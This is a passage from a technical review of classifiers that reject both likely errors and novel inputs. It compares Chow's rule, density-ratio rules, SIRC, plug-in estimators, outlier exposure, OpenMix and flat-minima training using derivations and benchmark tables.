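| 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 | reject |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.025 | 0.025 | keep |
| 6 | almost 0 | 75 | 75 | reject |

The rule accepts inputs whose distance from 0 is between about 0.70 and 3.66 and rejects the rest, including 14% of the known inputs. For comparison, each single-task rule can be set to reject 14% of them too.

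| Rule | Share of errors removed | Share of novel inputs caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 93% | 9% | 0.106 |
| Density ratio | 74% | 71% | 0.048 |
| Combined rule | 85% | 70% | 0.047 |

The combined rule catches almost as many novel inputs as the density-ratio rule and rejects clearly more errors. Its total cost is only slightly lower, because few known inputs fall between the two classes and the density-ratio rule already rejects inputs in part of that region. Chow's rule alone has a much higher total cost here.

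### Budgets and other formulations

Few users could name $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ directly. In the original objective they choose the weight $c$ for answering a novel input and the budget $b$ for rejections. Narasimhan and colleagues' solution then has a single unknown, a price $\lambda$ per rejection. If a share $\pi$ of test inputs is known, their rule rearranges to rejecting when

$$\frac{(1-c)\bigl(1-\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x)\bigr)\,p_{in}(x) + c\,p_{out}(x)}{\pi\,p_{in}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{out}(x)} > \lambda.$$

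The numerator is the loss that rejection avoids at $x$, and the denominator is the amount of budget it uses there. The classifier should reject the inputs where rejection avoids the most loss per unit of budget. Changing the budget requires only a new $\lambda$, not retraining the network.

In concurrent work, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form from three different statements of the problem. The first assigns a cost $\varepsilon_1$ to rejecting a known input, $\varepsilon_2$ to answering a novel one and $\varepsilon_3$ to rejecting a novel one, since even a correct rejection may require a second measurement. Let $R(x)$ be the conditional risk, the expected loss of the classifier's answer if $x$ is known. The optimal rule rejects when

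$$R(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > \varepsilon_1.$$

In this version, the weight on the novelty term depends on the share of novel inputs. With $\varepsilon_2=1$ and $\varepsilon_3=0$, the weight is 1 if half the test inputs are novel and about 0.01 if 1% are. As novel inputs become rarer, the rule approaches Chow's.

The second formulation replaces the costs with two limits set by the user: the minimum share of known inputs to accept and the maximum share of novel inputs to accept. Within these limits, the rejector minimises the error rate among the accepted known inputs. The third formulation replaces the limit on novel inputs with a minimum share of known inputs among everything accepted. In all three formulations, the optimal rejector thresholds $R(x)+\mu\,p_{out}(x)/p_{in}(x)$, where the constant $\mu$ depends on the requirements.

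Franc and colleagues illustrated the second version on synthetic data, where the rejector had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The error rate among accepted known inputs was 15.7% with the density ratio alone and 13.3% with the combined score. The conditional risk alone could not meet both limits. The density ratio and the combined score both had an AUROC of 0.88 for novelty detection, so that metric would not have shown the difference in error rate.

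A later paper by the same group, Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD* (2024), fixes the minimum share $t$ of known inputs to accept and minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the error rate among accepted known inputs plus $\alpha$ times the share of novel inputs accepted. The optimal score is

$$R(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}.$$

The factor $t$ appears because the error rate is an average over only the accepted known inputs. If we plot inputs by conditional risk and inverse density ratio, a straight line separates the accepted inputs from the rejected ones. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $t=0.9$, an input with a risk of 0.45 and an inverse ratio of 0 ranks equally with one that has a risk of 0 and an inverse ratio of 0.5.

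The optimal selector may have to choose at random for inputs on that line. Suppose it must accept 90% of known inputs, and 85% of them fall on the safe side of the line and 10% fall exactly on it. Accepting a random half of the inputs on the line meets the requirement, while accepting all of them would let through more errors or novel inputs than necessary. With continuous data, inputs almost never fall exactly on the line, so an ordinary threshold is enough.

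### SIRC multiplies instead of adding

Before these derivations, Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), had proposed a practical way to combine two scores. They wanted to improve the detection of novel inputs without losing the softmax's ability to rank errors, which scores designed for novelty often damage. Their method is called SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination:

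$$C = -\,(S_1^{max}-S_1)\,\bigl(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\bigr).$$

$S_1$ is a softmax score such as MSP, and $S_1^{max}$ is its highest possible value, which is 1 for MSP. $S_2$ is a score that tends to be lower for novel inputs and carries little information about errors. Xia and Bouganis tried two such scores. One is the size of the network's internal representation, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its components. The other is the residual score, which measures how far the representation lies outside the main directions in which the training data vary. Its sign is reversed so that a large departure gives a low score.

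The constants $a$ and $b$ are set using known inputs alone. By default, $a$ is three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, and higher values of $S_2$ bring it closer to 1, so the ranking among ordinary known inputs stays close to that of MSP. The factor is 2 when $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, and about 21 when it is six below. An input with an MSP of 0.9 and an $S_2$ three standard deviations below average ranks the same as an input with an MSP of 0.81 and an average $S_2$.

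Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. point out that the optimal rule does not have this form. The optimal sum gives evidence of novelty the same weight at every level of confidence, whereas in SIRC's product its effect shrinks as MSP approaches 1. At $x=6$ in the example with two normal classes, the first factor, one minus the largest posterior, is about $4\times10^{-11}$. With the density ratio as $S_2$ and the default constants, the second factor is below 2, so the product is almost zero. SIRC would therefore rank $x=6$ as the safest of the three points, although novel inputs are about 750 times as dense there as known ones.

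### Estimating the density ratio

Every version of the optimal rule requires the density ratio, which cannot be determined from known data alone. In the example with two normal classes, the known data are the same whether novel inputs are uniform or cluster around 0, so an algorithm given only these data must return the same rejector in both cases.

Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this. An algorithm that chooses between two or more different selectors using only known data cannot guarantee a nearly optimal choice for every pair of known and novel distributions, however much data it has. A score can still work well on the kinds of novelty that photographs usually contain.

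Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the ratio, and call both plug-in rules because each puts estimates into the optimal formula. The first, the black-box version, uses MSP for the largest posterior and an existing novelty score for the density ratio. This is convenient, but the scale of the novelty score now matters. Replacing the ratio with an increasing function of it doesn't affect the ranking for novelty detection alone, but it can change the order when the ratio is part of a sum. Suppose one input has an error probability of 0.3 and an inverse ratio of 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 0.25. The sums are 0.40 and 0.35, so the first input should be rejected first. If an estimate doubles both inverse ratios, the sums become 0.50 and 0.60, and the order reverses. The residual score and the size of the representation are not designed to match the scale of a density ratio.

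The second way is to learn the ratio from an unlabelled sample of inputs that the system has met in use. Such a sample mixes known and novel inputs. A classifier trained to tell the mixture from the known training data estimates $p_{mix}/p_{in}$, and if a share $m$ of the mixture is known,

$$\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = \frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{p_{mix}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}-m\right).$$

On an input that is certainly known, $p_{out}$ is zero and $p_{mix}/p_{in}$ equals $m$, so Narasimhan and colleagues estimate $m$ from a small set of such inputs. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, learns $m$ together with the ratio. Because the mixture also contains known inputs, no input can be assigned to the pure known sample with certainty. If the two samples are the same size and half the mixture is novel, the probability that an input came from the pure known sample is at most 2/3. POSCOD adds this maximum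 to the usual formula for a two-class probability and fits it to the data. This requires that the novel distribution not contain a portion of the known one, since otherwise the data could not determine $m$.

Narasimhan and colleagues proved that estimation errors raise the total cost above the optimum by at most twice the average error in the class probabilities, summed over classes, plus four times the average error in $p_{in}/(p_{in}+p_{out})$, the probability that an input is known when half the inputs are novel. An average error of 0.05 in this last probability could therefore add as much as 0.2 to the total cost. The optimal cost in the normal example is only 0.047, so the bound gives little practical assurance unless the estimates are very accurate.

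### Tests with different shares and costs

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained three network designs five times each and used nine sets of novel images, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to random noise. SIRC worked as intended, but the average gain was modest. One version combined the residual score with the entropy of the softmax outputs, which is low when one class dominates. For ResNet-50, adding the residual raised the average AUROC for separating novel inputs from correctly classified known ones from 91.8% to 93.4%. The AUROC for separating errors from correct answers stayed at about 90.1%.

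Most of the benefit came from unusual images. With the threshold set to keep 95% of correct answers, the share of random-noise images that passed fell from 52% to 5%, while the share for the closely related classes stayed at about 59%. A second score can perform badly without harming SIRC much. On colonoscopy images, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38%, below chance, but combining it with entropy through SIRC lowered performance by only 0.2 points.

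Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of known inputs and the relative cost of an error on a known input, holding the other at one half each time. MSP was best when errors on known inputs accounted for most of the risk. As novel inputs became more common or more costly, the other methods improved relative to MSP, and some overtook it. The energy score and ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, beat MSP when novel inputs were common and came from the more distant sets, such as textures and noise. On the sets closest to the known classes, they were worse than MSP at every setting. SIRC with entropy and the residual beat MSP most consistently and did worse only when errors on known inputs accounted for nearly all the risk. These crossovers agree with the optimal rule, in which the weight on novelty grows with the share and cost of novel inputs. They also make it hard to choose a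 score in practice, because a user can set the costs but often doesn't know how many novel inputs to expect.

Narasimhan and colleagues found a similar dependence in tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used photographs of house numbers as novel inputs and measured a joint AURC, which averages the weighted SCOD loss per accepted input over all rejection rates. The values are comparable only within a row.

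| Share of novel inputs | MSP | SIRC with residual | Plug-in with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.442 | 0.378 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.719 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when only 1% of inputs are novel, because there are few to catch, or when 99% are, because almost any answer is a mistake. These results use a weight of 0.75 for answering a novel input and 0.25 for an error on a known one. In the test where half the inputs were novel, the plug-in rule's advantage over MSP was 0.024 with equal weights and 0.149 with a weight of 0.9 on novel inputs.

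### Plug-in rules without novel training data

The main CIFAR-100 tests used five sources of novel images, with equal numbers of known and novel inputs. The black-box rules and SIRC used the same second scores, so differences between their results come from how they combine the scores. The last row shows the version that learns the density ratio, trained here on a mixture of known images and random photographs from other sources.

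| Joint AURC | House numbers | Places (scenes) | LSUN (scenes) | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 |
| SIRC, size | 0.279 | 0.334 | 0.302 | 0.385 | 0.316 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 |
| Plug-in, size | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.245 |
| Plug-in, residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 |
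| Plug-in, learned ratio | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

These figures are from the published 2024 version. In the July 2023 preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues reported 0.318 for MSP and 0.295 for SIRC with the size score on house numbers. The corresponding plug-in rule's figure, 0.223, was the same in both versions, as was the order of the three methods.

Both black-box rules beat both versions of SIRC on all five sets, which is good but limited evidence for adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Narasimhan and colleagues assume that the share of novel inputs in the test is known, and they tune $\lambda$ on samples that include novel inputs from the test source, whereas SIRC's constants come from known data only. Their report that the best plug-in rule beats the other methods by a statistically significant margin on every set cannot be right for Places, where the best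 plug-in rule scored 0.306 and outlier exposure, an older method that trains the classifier to be uncertain on example novel images, scored 0.304. No single plug-in rule was best on every set, so a user would still have to know which one to pick.

On the full ImageNet, with a pre-trained network and no novel training images, the results were more mixed.

| Joint AURC | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, size |
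|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

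The plug-in rule with the residual was the best method on the first five sets but worse than MSP on the other three. It fell furthest behind MSP on ImageNet-O, whose makers used a trained network to make the set hard for classifiers. With the size score, the plug-in rule was worse than MSP on all eight sets. In another test, with 200 ImageNet classes and novel images from closely related classes, MSP scored 0.209, SIRC with the residual 0.204 and the plug-in rule with the residual 0.247.

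Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the losses to the second scores, which detect novelty poorly on these sets. They acknowledge that when the ratio estimates are inaccurate, the plug-in rules often do worse than SIRC using the same estimates. Judging from the formulas, this is because SIRC's second factor stays close to 1 for most inputs, so a misleading score has little effect, whereas a wrong ratio in the plug-in sum can outweigh a correct posterior. The combined rule is optimal when the posterior and the ratio are both correct, but a bad enough ratio makes it worse than leaving the ratio out.

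### When the ratio comes from the right novel inputs

Franc and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the system has been trained on examples of the kind of novel input it will face. They used five sets of novel photographs and a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. For each set, they used POSCOD to learn the ratio from a mixture of half known and half novel inputs, training on part of the set and testing only on the rest. Their measure is the SCOD risk in per cent, averaged over the required shares of accepted known inputs, with equal weights on errors and accepted novel inputs. Lower is better.

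| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Sum with learned ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The sum cuts the risk of MSP by about half or more, although the learned ratio alone is worse than MSP on four of the five sets. This shows that the two scores carry different information. Most of the gain disappeared when Franc and colleagues combined MSP with existing novelty scores that use no novel training data. On SSB-hard, the best sum they list scored 17.4 and the best SIRC combination 17.0, against 17.5 for MSP alone. SIRC was also ahead on NINCO. Knowing the form of the optimal rule therefore helped little without a good density ratio.

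The product form of SIRC may also matter less than the table suggests. In another experiment, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from clean novel samples and compared the default constants with constants tuned on the test data. Tuning lowered SIRC's risk on SSB-hard from 13.2 to 6.6, close to the tuned sum's 5.9. On NINCO, the tuned SIRC was slightly ahead (6.61 against 6.67). The comparison suggests that much of SIRC's disadvantage comes from its default constants. Users can't tune on the test data, however, and the sum has the advantage that theory gives its weight.

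### When the training outliers are the wrong ones

Narasimhan and colleagues also trained their learned-ratio rule on CIFAR-100 with different sources of novel images. In the last row below, the novel training images came from the same source as the test images.

| Source of novel training images | House numbers | Places | LSUN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.388 |
| Random photographs | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.187 |
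| OpenImages photographs | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| Same source as the test | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

On house numbers, the rule did slightly worse than MSP when trained with OpenImages photographs, which show everyday scenes and objects, but much better when trained with house numbers. The mismatch did no harm on the resized LSUN scenes, and on Places, training with OpenImages photographs gave a better result than training with images from Places itself. However, novel images made up 90% of the unlabelled mixture in the two mismatched rows and only 10% in the matched row, so the larger supply of novel images may have compensated for the mismatch.

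Random photographs also helped when the test inputs were CIFAR-100 images with added noise and other corruptions. The learned-ratio rule scored 0.185, against 0.359 for MSP and 0.343 for the plug-in rule with the residual. However, this test counts every answer to a corrupted image as a mistake, even if the classifier names the right class, so a detector can score better by rejecting images that the classifier would get right.

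Whether example outliers help therefore depends on how well they represent the novel inputs that appear later. A user who could be sure of that would already know much of what the density ratio is supposed to provide. On house numbers, the plug-in rule with the residual scored 0.205 without any novel training images, better than the learned ratio did with any of the three sources.

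## Experiments on whether novelty scores find a classifier's errors

SIRC and the plug-in rules keep MSP and add a novelty score to it. A user might instead replace MSP with a score that detects novelty better, and Zhu and colleagues tested how this affects error detection. They trained three kinds of image network (ResNet-110, WideResNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. They then measured how well different methods ranked correct answers above wrong ones, using only images from the known classes.

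Six of the methods came from research on novelty detection. Four of these are scores computed from an ordinary trained network: the maximum logit, the energy score, ReAct and ODIN. ReAct caps unusually strong activations. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax and slightly alters the input image. The other two methods change the training. LogitNorm keeps the norm of the logit vector constant during training, and outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on example outliers.

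The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-100, in per cent. Each novelty figure is an average over six sets of novel images, including textures, scenes and house numbers. The novelty figures for outlier exposure come from *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group that used the same networks.

| Method | Errors: ResNet | Errors: WideResNet | Errors: DenseNet | Novelty: ResNet | Novelty: WideResNet | Novelty: DenseNet |
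|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.91 | 88.50 | 86.20 | 74.21 | 77.96 | 76.79 |
| Maximum logit | 77.73 | 85.62 | 79.14 | 76.61 | 79.75 | 80.48 |
| Energy | 76.80 | 85.05 | 78.03 | 76.43 | 79.89 | 80.87 |
| ReAct | 74.87 | 85.43 | 68.05 | – | – | – |
| ODIN | 68.95 | 81.02 | 75.71 | 76.55 | 79.57 | 80.53 |
| LogitNorm (training) | 79.56 | 82.23 | 78.14 | 82.50 | 86.60 | 82.10 |
| Outlier exposure (training) | 83.81 | 86.36 | 84.25 | 86.33 | 90.07 | 88.51 |

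### Scores computed after training

Computing a score after training doesn't change the classifier's predicted labels, so MSP and the energy score have the same errors to find, and any difference in AUROC comes from how they rank the inputs. MSP had a higher AUROC than all four alternatives on every network and both datasets, by 1 to 18 percentage points. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, its 8-point lead over the energy score was far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1 point for the energy score and 0.1 for MSP.

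The same network mislabels 26.7% of the test images when it rejects none. Its AURC is 8.9% with MSP, 12.9% with the energy score and 16.8% with ODIN. When each score's threshold is set to keep 95% of correct answers, MSP also keeps 66% of the errors, the energy score 74% and ODIN 80%.

The maximum logit, energy and ODIN improved novelty detection by only about 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100, and by less on CIFAR-10. On all three networks and both datasets, each score lost more points on detecting errors than it gained on detecting novel inputs. This trade-off would be worthwhile only for a user who cares much more about novel inputs than about errors.

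Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million images. They trained a ResNet-18 (70.2% accuracy) and a ResNet-50 (76.1%). MSP again found errors better than the novelty methods did, so the pattern is not limited to the very small CIFAR images.

### How large logits can hide an error

The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the overall size of the logits, while MSP depends only on the gaps between them. Suppose the animal behind the fence in the earlier example produces logits of 6 for cat and 5.8 for dog. Both logits are large because the animal's fur, ears and legs fit both classes.

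| Picture | Logits (cat, dog) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat portrait | 4, 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Animal behind a fence | 6, 5.8 | 0.55 | 6 | 6.60 |
| Aeroplane | 1, −2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

MSP rejects the picture of the animal first, which is right for finding errors. The other two scores reject the aeroplane first and the animal last.

The energy score even gives some credit for ambiguity. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the definition of the softmax implies

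$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} = \max_k z_k - \log(\text{MSP}).$$

Since MSP is below 1, the last term raises the energy score, and raises it more when MSP is lower. So if two inputs have the same maximum logit, the energy score ranks the more ambiguous one as safer. We therefore expect the energy score to be slightly worse than the maximum logit at finding errors, and it was in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

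ODIN has a related problem. When the logits are divided by 1,000, the softmax becomes almost linear, and with $K$ classes its largest output is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{\max_k z_k-\bar z}{1000}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the leading class is above the average class, and the runner-up hardly matters. Suppose one picture has logits of 10 and 9.8 for two of 100 classes and 0 for the rest, and another has a single logit of 8 and 0 for the rest. The leads over the average are 9.8 and 7.9, so ODIN's softmax ranks the first picture as safer. Their ordinary MSPs are 0.55 and 0.97. (ODIN's change to the input image also affects its score, so this is only part of the explanation.)

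These examples exaggerate the conflict. Many ambiguous photographs produce smaller logits than clear ones, which is why the energy score still has an AUROC of 77 to 85% for errors on CIFAR-100. Its deficit may also come partly from being a poor estimate of the density ratio, and not only from the difference between the two optimal rules. A calculation with known distributions can separate these two causes, but an experiment on an image benchmark cannot, because nobody knows the true posteriors or densities of photographs.

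### Training methods change the errors themselves

Comparisons between training methods are harder to interpret, because each method produces a different classifier with different errors. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong. Ten of the errors have lower confidence than every correct answer, and the other ten are spread evenly among the correct answers, so the AUROC is 75%. Better training corrects five of the low-confidence errors, and the corrected answers have typical confidence for correct answers. The classifier now makes fewer errors and no new ones, but the AUROC falls to 67% because a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to detect.

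RegMixup, which adds blends of training images to the originals, had a similar effect. In Zhu, Cheng and colleagues' tests with WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.1% but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 93.1% to 92.3%. The AURC, which also depends on how many errors the classifier makes, improved from 0.0048 to 0.0034.

This explanation does not apply to LogitNorm and outlier exposure, since both lowered accuracy. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 71.2% and raised the AURC from 0.089 to 0.103. Zhu and colleagues also report how far each AURC lies above the best value possible at that accuracy. By this measure, about half of the increase from outlier exposure came from the additional errors and half from a worse ranking. LogitNorm raised the AURC to 0.118, and about four fifths of that increase came from a worse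 ranking.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to compression, meaning that training a network to separate known images from outliers lowers its confidence on correct answers and brings it closer to its confidence on wrong ones. Compression lowers the AUROC only if it also changes the order of the scores, which happens when some inputs lose more confidence than others.

The loss function of outlier exposure shows how this can happen. It adds the usual loss on known images to $\lambda$ times a penalty for uneven probabilities on outliers, with $\lambda=0.5$ in these experiments. Let $m$ be the largest posterior at some input and $d$ the density of known inputs divided by the density of training outliers there. The network that minimises the expected loss then has an MSP of

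$$\frac{d\,m+\lambda/K}{d+\lambda}.$$

With 100 classes, a picture with $m=0.95$ and $d=1$ gets an MSP of 0.64, because outliers are as common as known inputs in that region. A more typical but more ambiguous picture with $m=0.70$ and $d=20$ gets 0.68. MSP now rejects the first picture before the second, which is the reverse of the order under Chow's rule. If outliers never occurred near known inputs, $d$ would be infinite and MSP would still equal $m$, so the conflict depends on how much outliers and known inputs overlap.

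Zhu, Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of compression in the networks' internal representations by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio, meaning that each class formed a tighter cluster. Tight clusters can help keep novel inputs out, but a misclassified image usually lies inside or near the cluster of the wrong class, where it becomes harder to distinguish from that class's own images. This evidence is correlational, since they did not vary cluster tightness separately from the training method.

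Training methods that use no outliers can also make errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, a calibration technique, replaces a target probability of 1 for the correct class with 0.95 and shares the remaining 0.05 among the other classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, it reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 90.1% to 81.4%. Focal loss, which puts less weight on training images that the network already classifies well, reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7% but also slightly lowered the AUROC, to 84.6%.

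### Training methods that improve error detection

The case against outlier exposure is weaker than the case against the energy score. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call outlier exposure "more of a hindrance than a help" for finding errors, and they are right if that is the only task. On CIFAR-10, error detection fell by 0.1 points or less for two of the three networks, which is within the variation between runs, and by 1.7 points for the third. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 1 to 2 points, while novelty detection improved by about 12 points. A user who expects many novel inputs might well accept this trade-off, though the AURC on known inputs also rose by 16 to 32%.

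The paper's own method, OpenMix, uses the same outliers differently. It adds one extra class to the network for outliers and blends each outlier with a training image from a known class, mixing their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 60% dog and 40% outlier has a target of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for the extra class. At test time, the confidence score is the largest probability among the original classes. This is meant to train the network to recognize uncertain inputs without lowering its confidence on clear ones.

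Separate tests of the two components suggest that the even target probabilities cause much of the damage. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110, blending outliers with known images but keeping the even target for the outlier part reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 84.9% to 82.5%. Adding the extra class without blending raised it to 85.5% but lowered accuracy by 2 points. With both components, the AUROC was 85.8% and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. Random noise also worked as a source of outliers on CIFAR-10, though less well than real images, so the benefit does not depend entirely on learning what novel objects look like.

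Zhu and colleagues propose a different method, FMFP, which uses no outliers. They noticed that the AUROC for errors often falls late in training while accuracy is still rising. To prevent this, FMFP looks for a flat minimum, a setting of the network's weights at which small changes barely increase the loss. It averages the weights from later stages of training and computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is especially high. They reason that a correct answer with a wide confidence margin is more likely to stay correct after a small change in the weights.

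The following results are all AUROC percentages for ResNet-110 with MSP as the score. They include CRL, an older error-detection method that trains the network's confidence to reflect how often it has classified each training image correctly.

| Training | CIFAR-10: errors | CIFAR-10: novelty | CIFAR-100: errors | CIFAR-100: novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.13 | 89.85 | 84.91 | 74.21 |
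| Outlier exposure | 90.02 | 98.04 | 83.81 | 86.33 |
| OpenMix | 92.09 | 93.22 | 85.83 | 75.95 |
| CRL | 93.59 | 91.21 | 86.63 | 72.72 |
| Flat minima (FMFP) | 94.07 | 93.83 | 87.38 | 72.92 |

OpenMix improves on ordinary training in every column, and it also did so on the other two networks. This is good evidence that training can help with both tasks at once. But OpenMix is still far behind outlier exposure in novelty detection, by 10 points on CIFAR-100, so calling it a unified solution goes too far.

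Flat minima also helped with both tasks on CIFAR-10, but the novelty results on CIFAR-100 are mixed. MSP's AUROC fell slightly on ResNet-110 and rose from 78.0% to 81.5% on WideResNet. For DenseNet, the 2023 paper reports 77.6% and the 2024 paper reports 71.3% for the same method, against 76.8% for ordinary training. The energy score gave the best novelty results with flat minima, reaching 80.2% on ResNet-110, so a user who wanted the best result on each task would still need two scores for one network. CRL improved error detection on all three CIFAR-100 networks but made novelty detection slightly worse on all three.

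### Tests on video, and tests that combine the tasks

Since both Zhu papers share networks and baseline results, they count as one body of evidence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, provide a more independent test. They trained classifiers to recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. They then compared scores on the same trained classifier. The AUROC for errors, in per cent, was:

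| Dataset | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.28 | 87.87 | 85.65 | 85.03 |
| HAC | 89.27 | 89.46 | 85.12 | 84.80 |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.33 | 86.85 | 81.25 | 80.12 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.52 | 76.83 | 76.92 | 76.67 |

On the first three datasets, MSP leads the maximum logit and energy by 3 to 7 points. Entropy, which also depends only on the softmax outputs, stays within half a point of MSP. This fits the explanation based on the size of the logits, and so does energy again scoring below the maximum logit on every dataset. But on EPIC-Kitchens all four scores are almost equal, so the conflict does not appear on every dataset. The choice of metric can also reverse the result. On HAC, at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers, 67% of errors pass with MSP but only 59% with the maximum logit or energy.

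In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) tested four novelty detectors on CIFAR-10 to see which known inputs they confuse with novel ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known images, the detectors also accepted between 11% and 37% of novel inputs when the known images were all correctly classified, and between 39% and 85% when they were all misclassified. Misclassified images therefore get scores closer to those of novel inputs than correctly classified images do, which helps to explain why novelty scores find errors better than chance.

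LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, makes use of this resemblance. The network learns a temperature for each input, a number that divides the logits, and can reduce its training loss by lowering its confidence where it is wrong. The training errors thus serve as stand-ins for novel inputs. The method fails when there are too few of them. In a test with handwritten digits as known inputs and textures as novel ones, the AUROC was 95.5% when training accuracy was 88%, but only 7.9% when it reached 98%. (It was also poor after the first pass through the data, when accuracy was 49%.)

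Other recent work treats the conflict as a reason to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using uncertainty scores to detect novel inputs conflates ambiguity with novelty, and that neither outlier exposure nor larger models and datasets fix this. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) trains separate low-rank adapters (small sets of additional weights) for different kinds of failure and combines them so that a user can adjust the balance.

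Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if it passes a threshold on each of two scores. Separate evaluations can leave a user without a clear choice, as one of their experiments shows. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 normally and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as novel inputs, but its MSP had a worse AURC on the known images. When they tested known and novel images together and counted every accepted novel image as an error, the normally trained network did better.

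The joint F1 score balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. It uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. Two scores cannot do worse than one on this measure, because one threshold can be set low enough to accept everything, which leaves only the other score in effect. Some of the advantage of using two scores therefore comes from choosing thresholds on the test data, and a user who has to choose them beforehand may not obtain it. The size of the gain is more informative than whether there is one. Adding a novelty score to MSP helped substantially when the novel images were very different from the known classes, but only marginally when they were similar.

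## What benchmarks reward

Researchers usually compare novelty detectors by their AUROC in separating known inputs from novel ones. Many of their papers state the wider aim of stopping a classifier from giving wrong answers in use. But the known inputs include those that the classifier gets wrong, and a detector scores higher by accepting them.

### The pairs of groups behind each AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of inputs from different groups. The three groups here are correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and novel inputs, which give three kinds of pair. Each protocol uses one or two of them.

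| Protocol | Pairs it compares |
|---|---|
| Misclassification AUROC | correct above wrong |
| Novelty AUROC | correct above novel, wrong above novel |
| Novelty AUROC without the classifier's errors | correct above novel |
| Joint AUROC | correct above wrong, correct above novel |

The joint version fits SCOD. It ignores the order of wrong and novel inputs, because the classifier should reject both.

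The density ratio has the highest possible novelty AUROC, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this holds for new classes, corruptions and different domains. Practical scores have a lower novelty AUROC, which depends on how they treat the classifier's errors.

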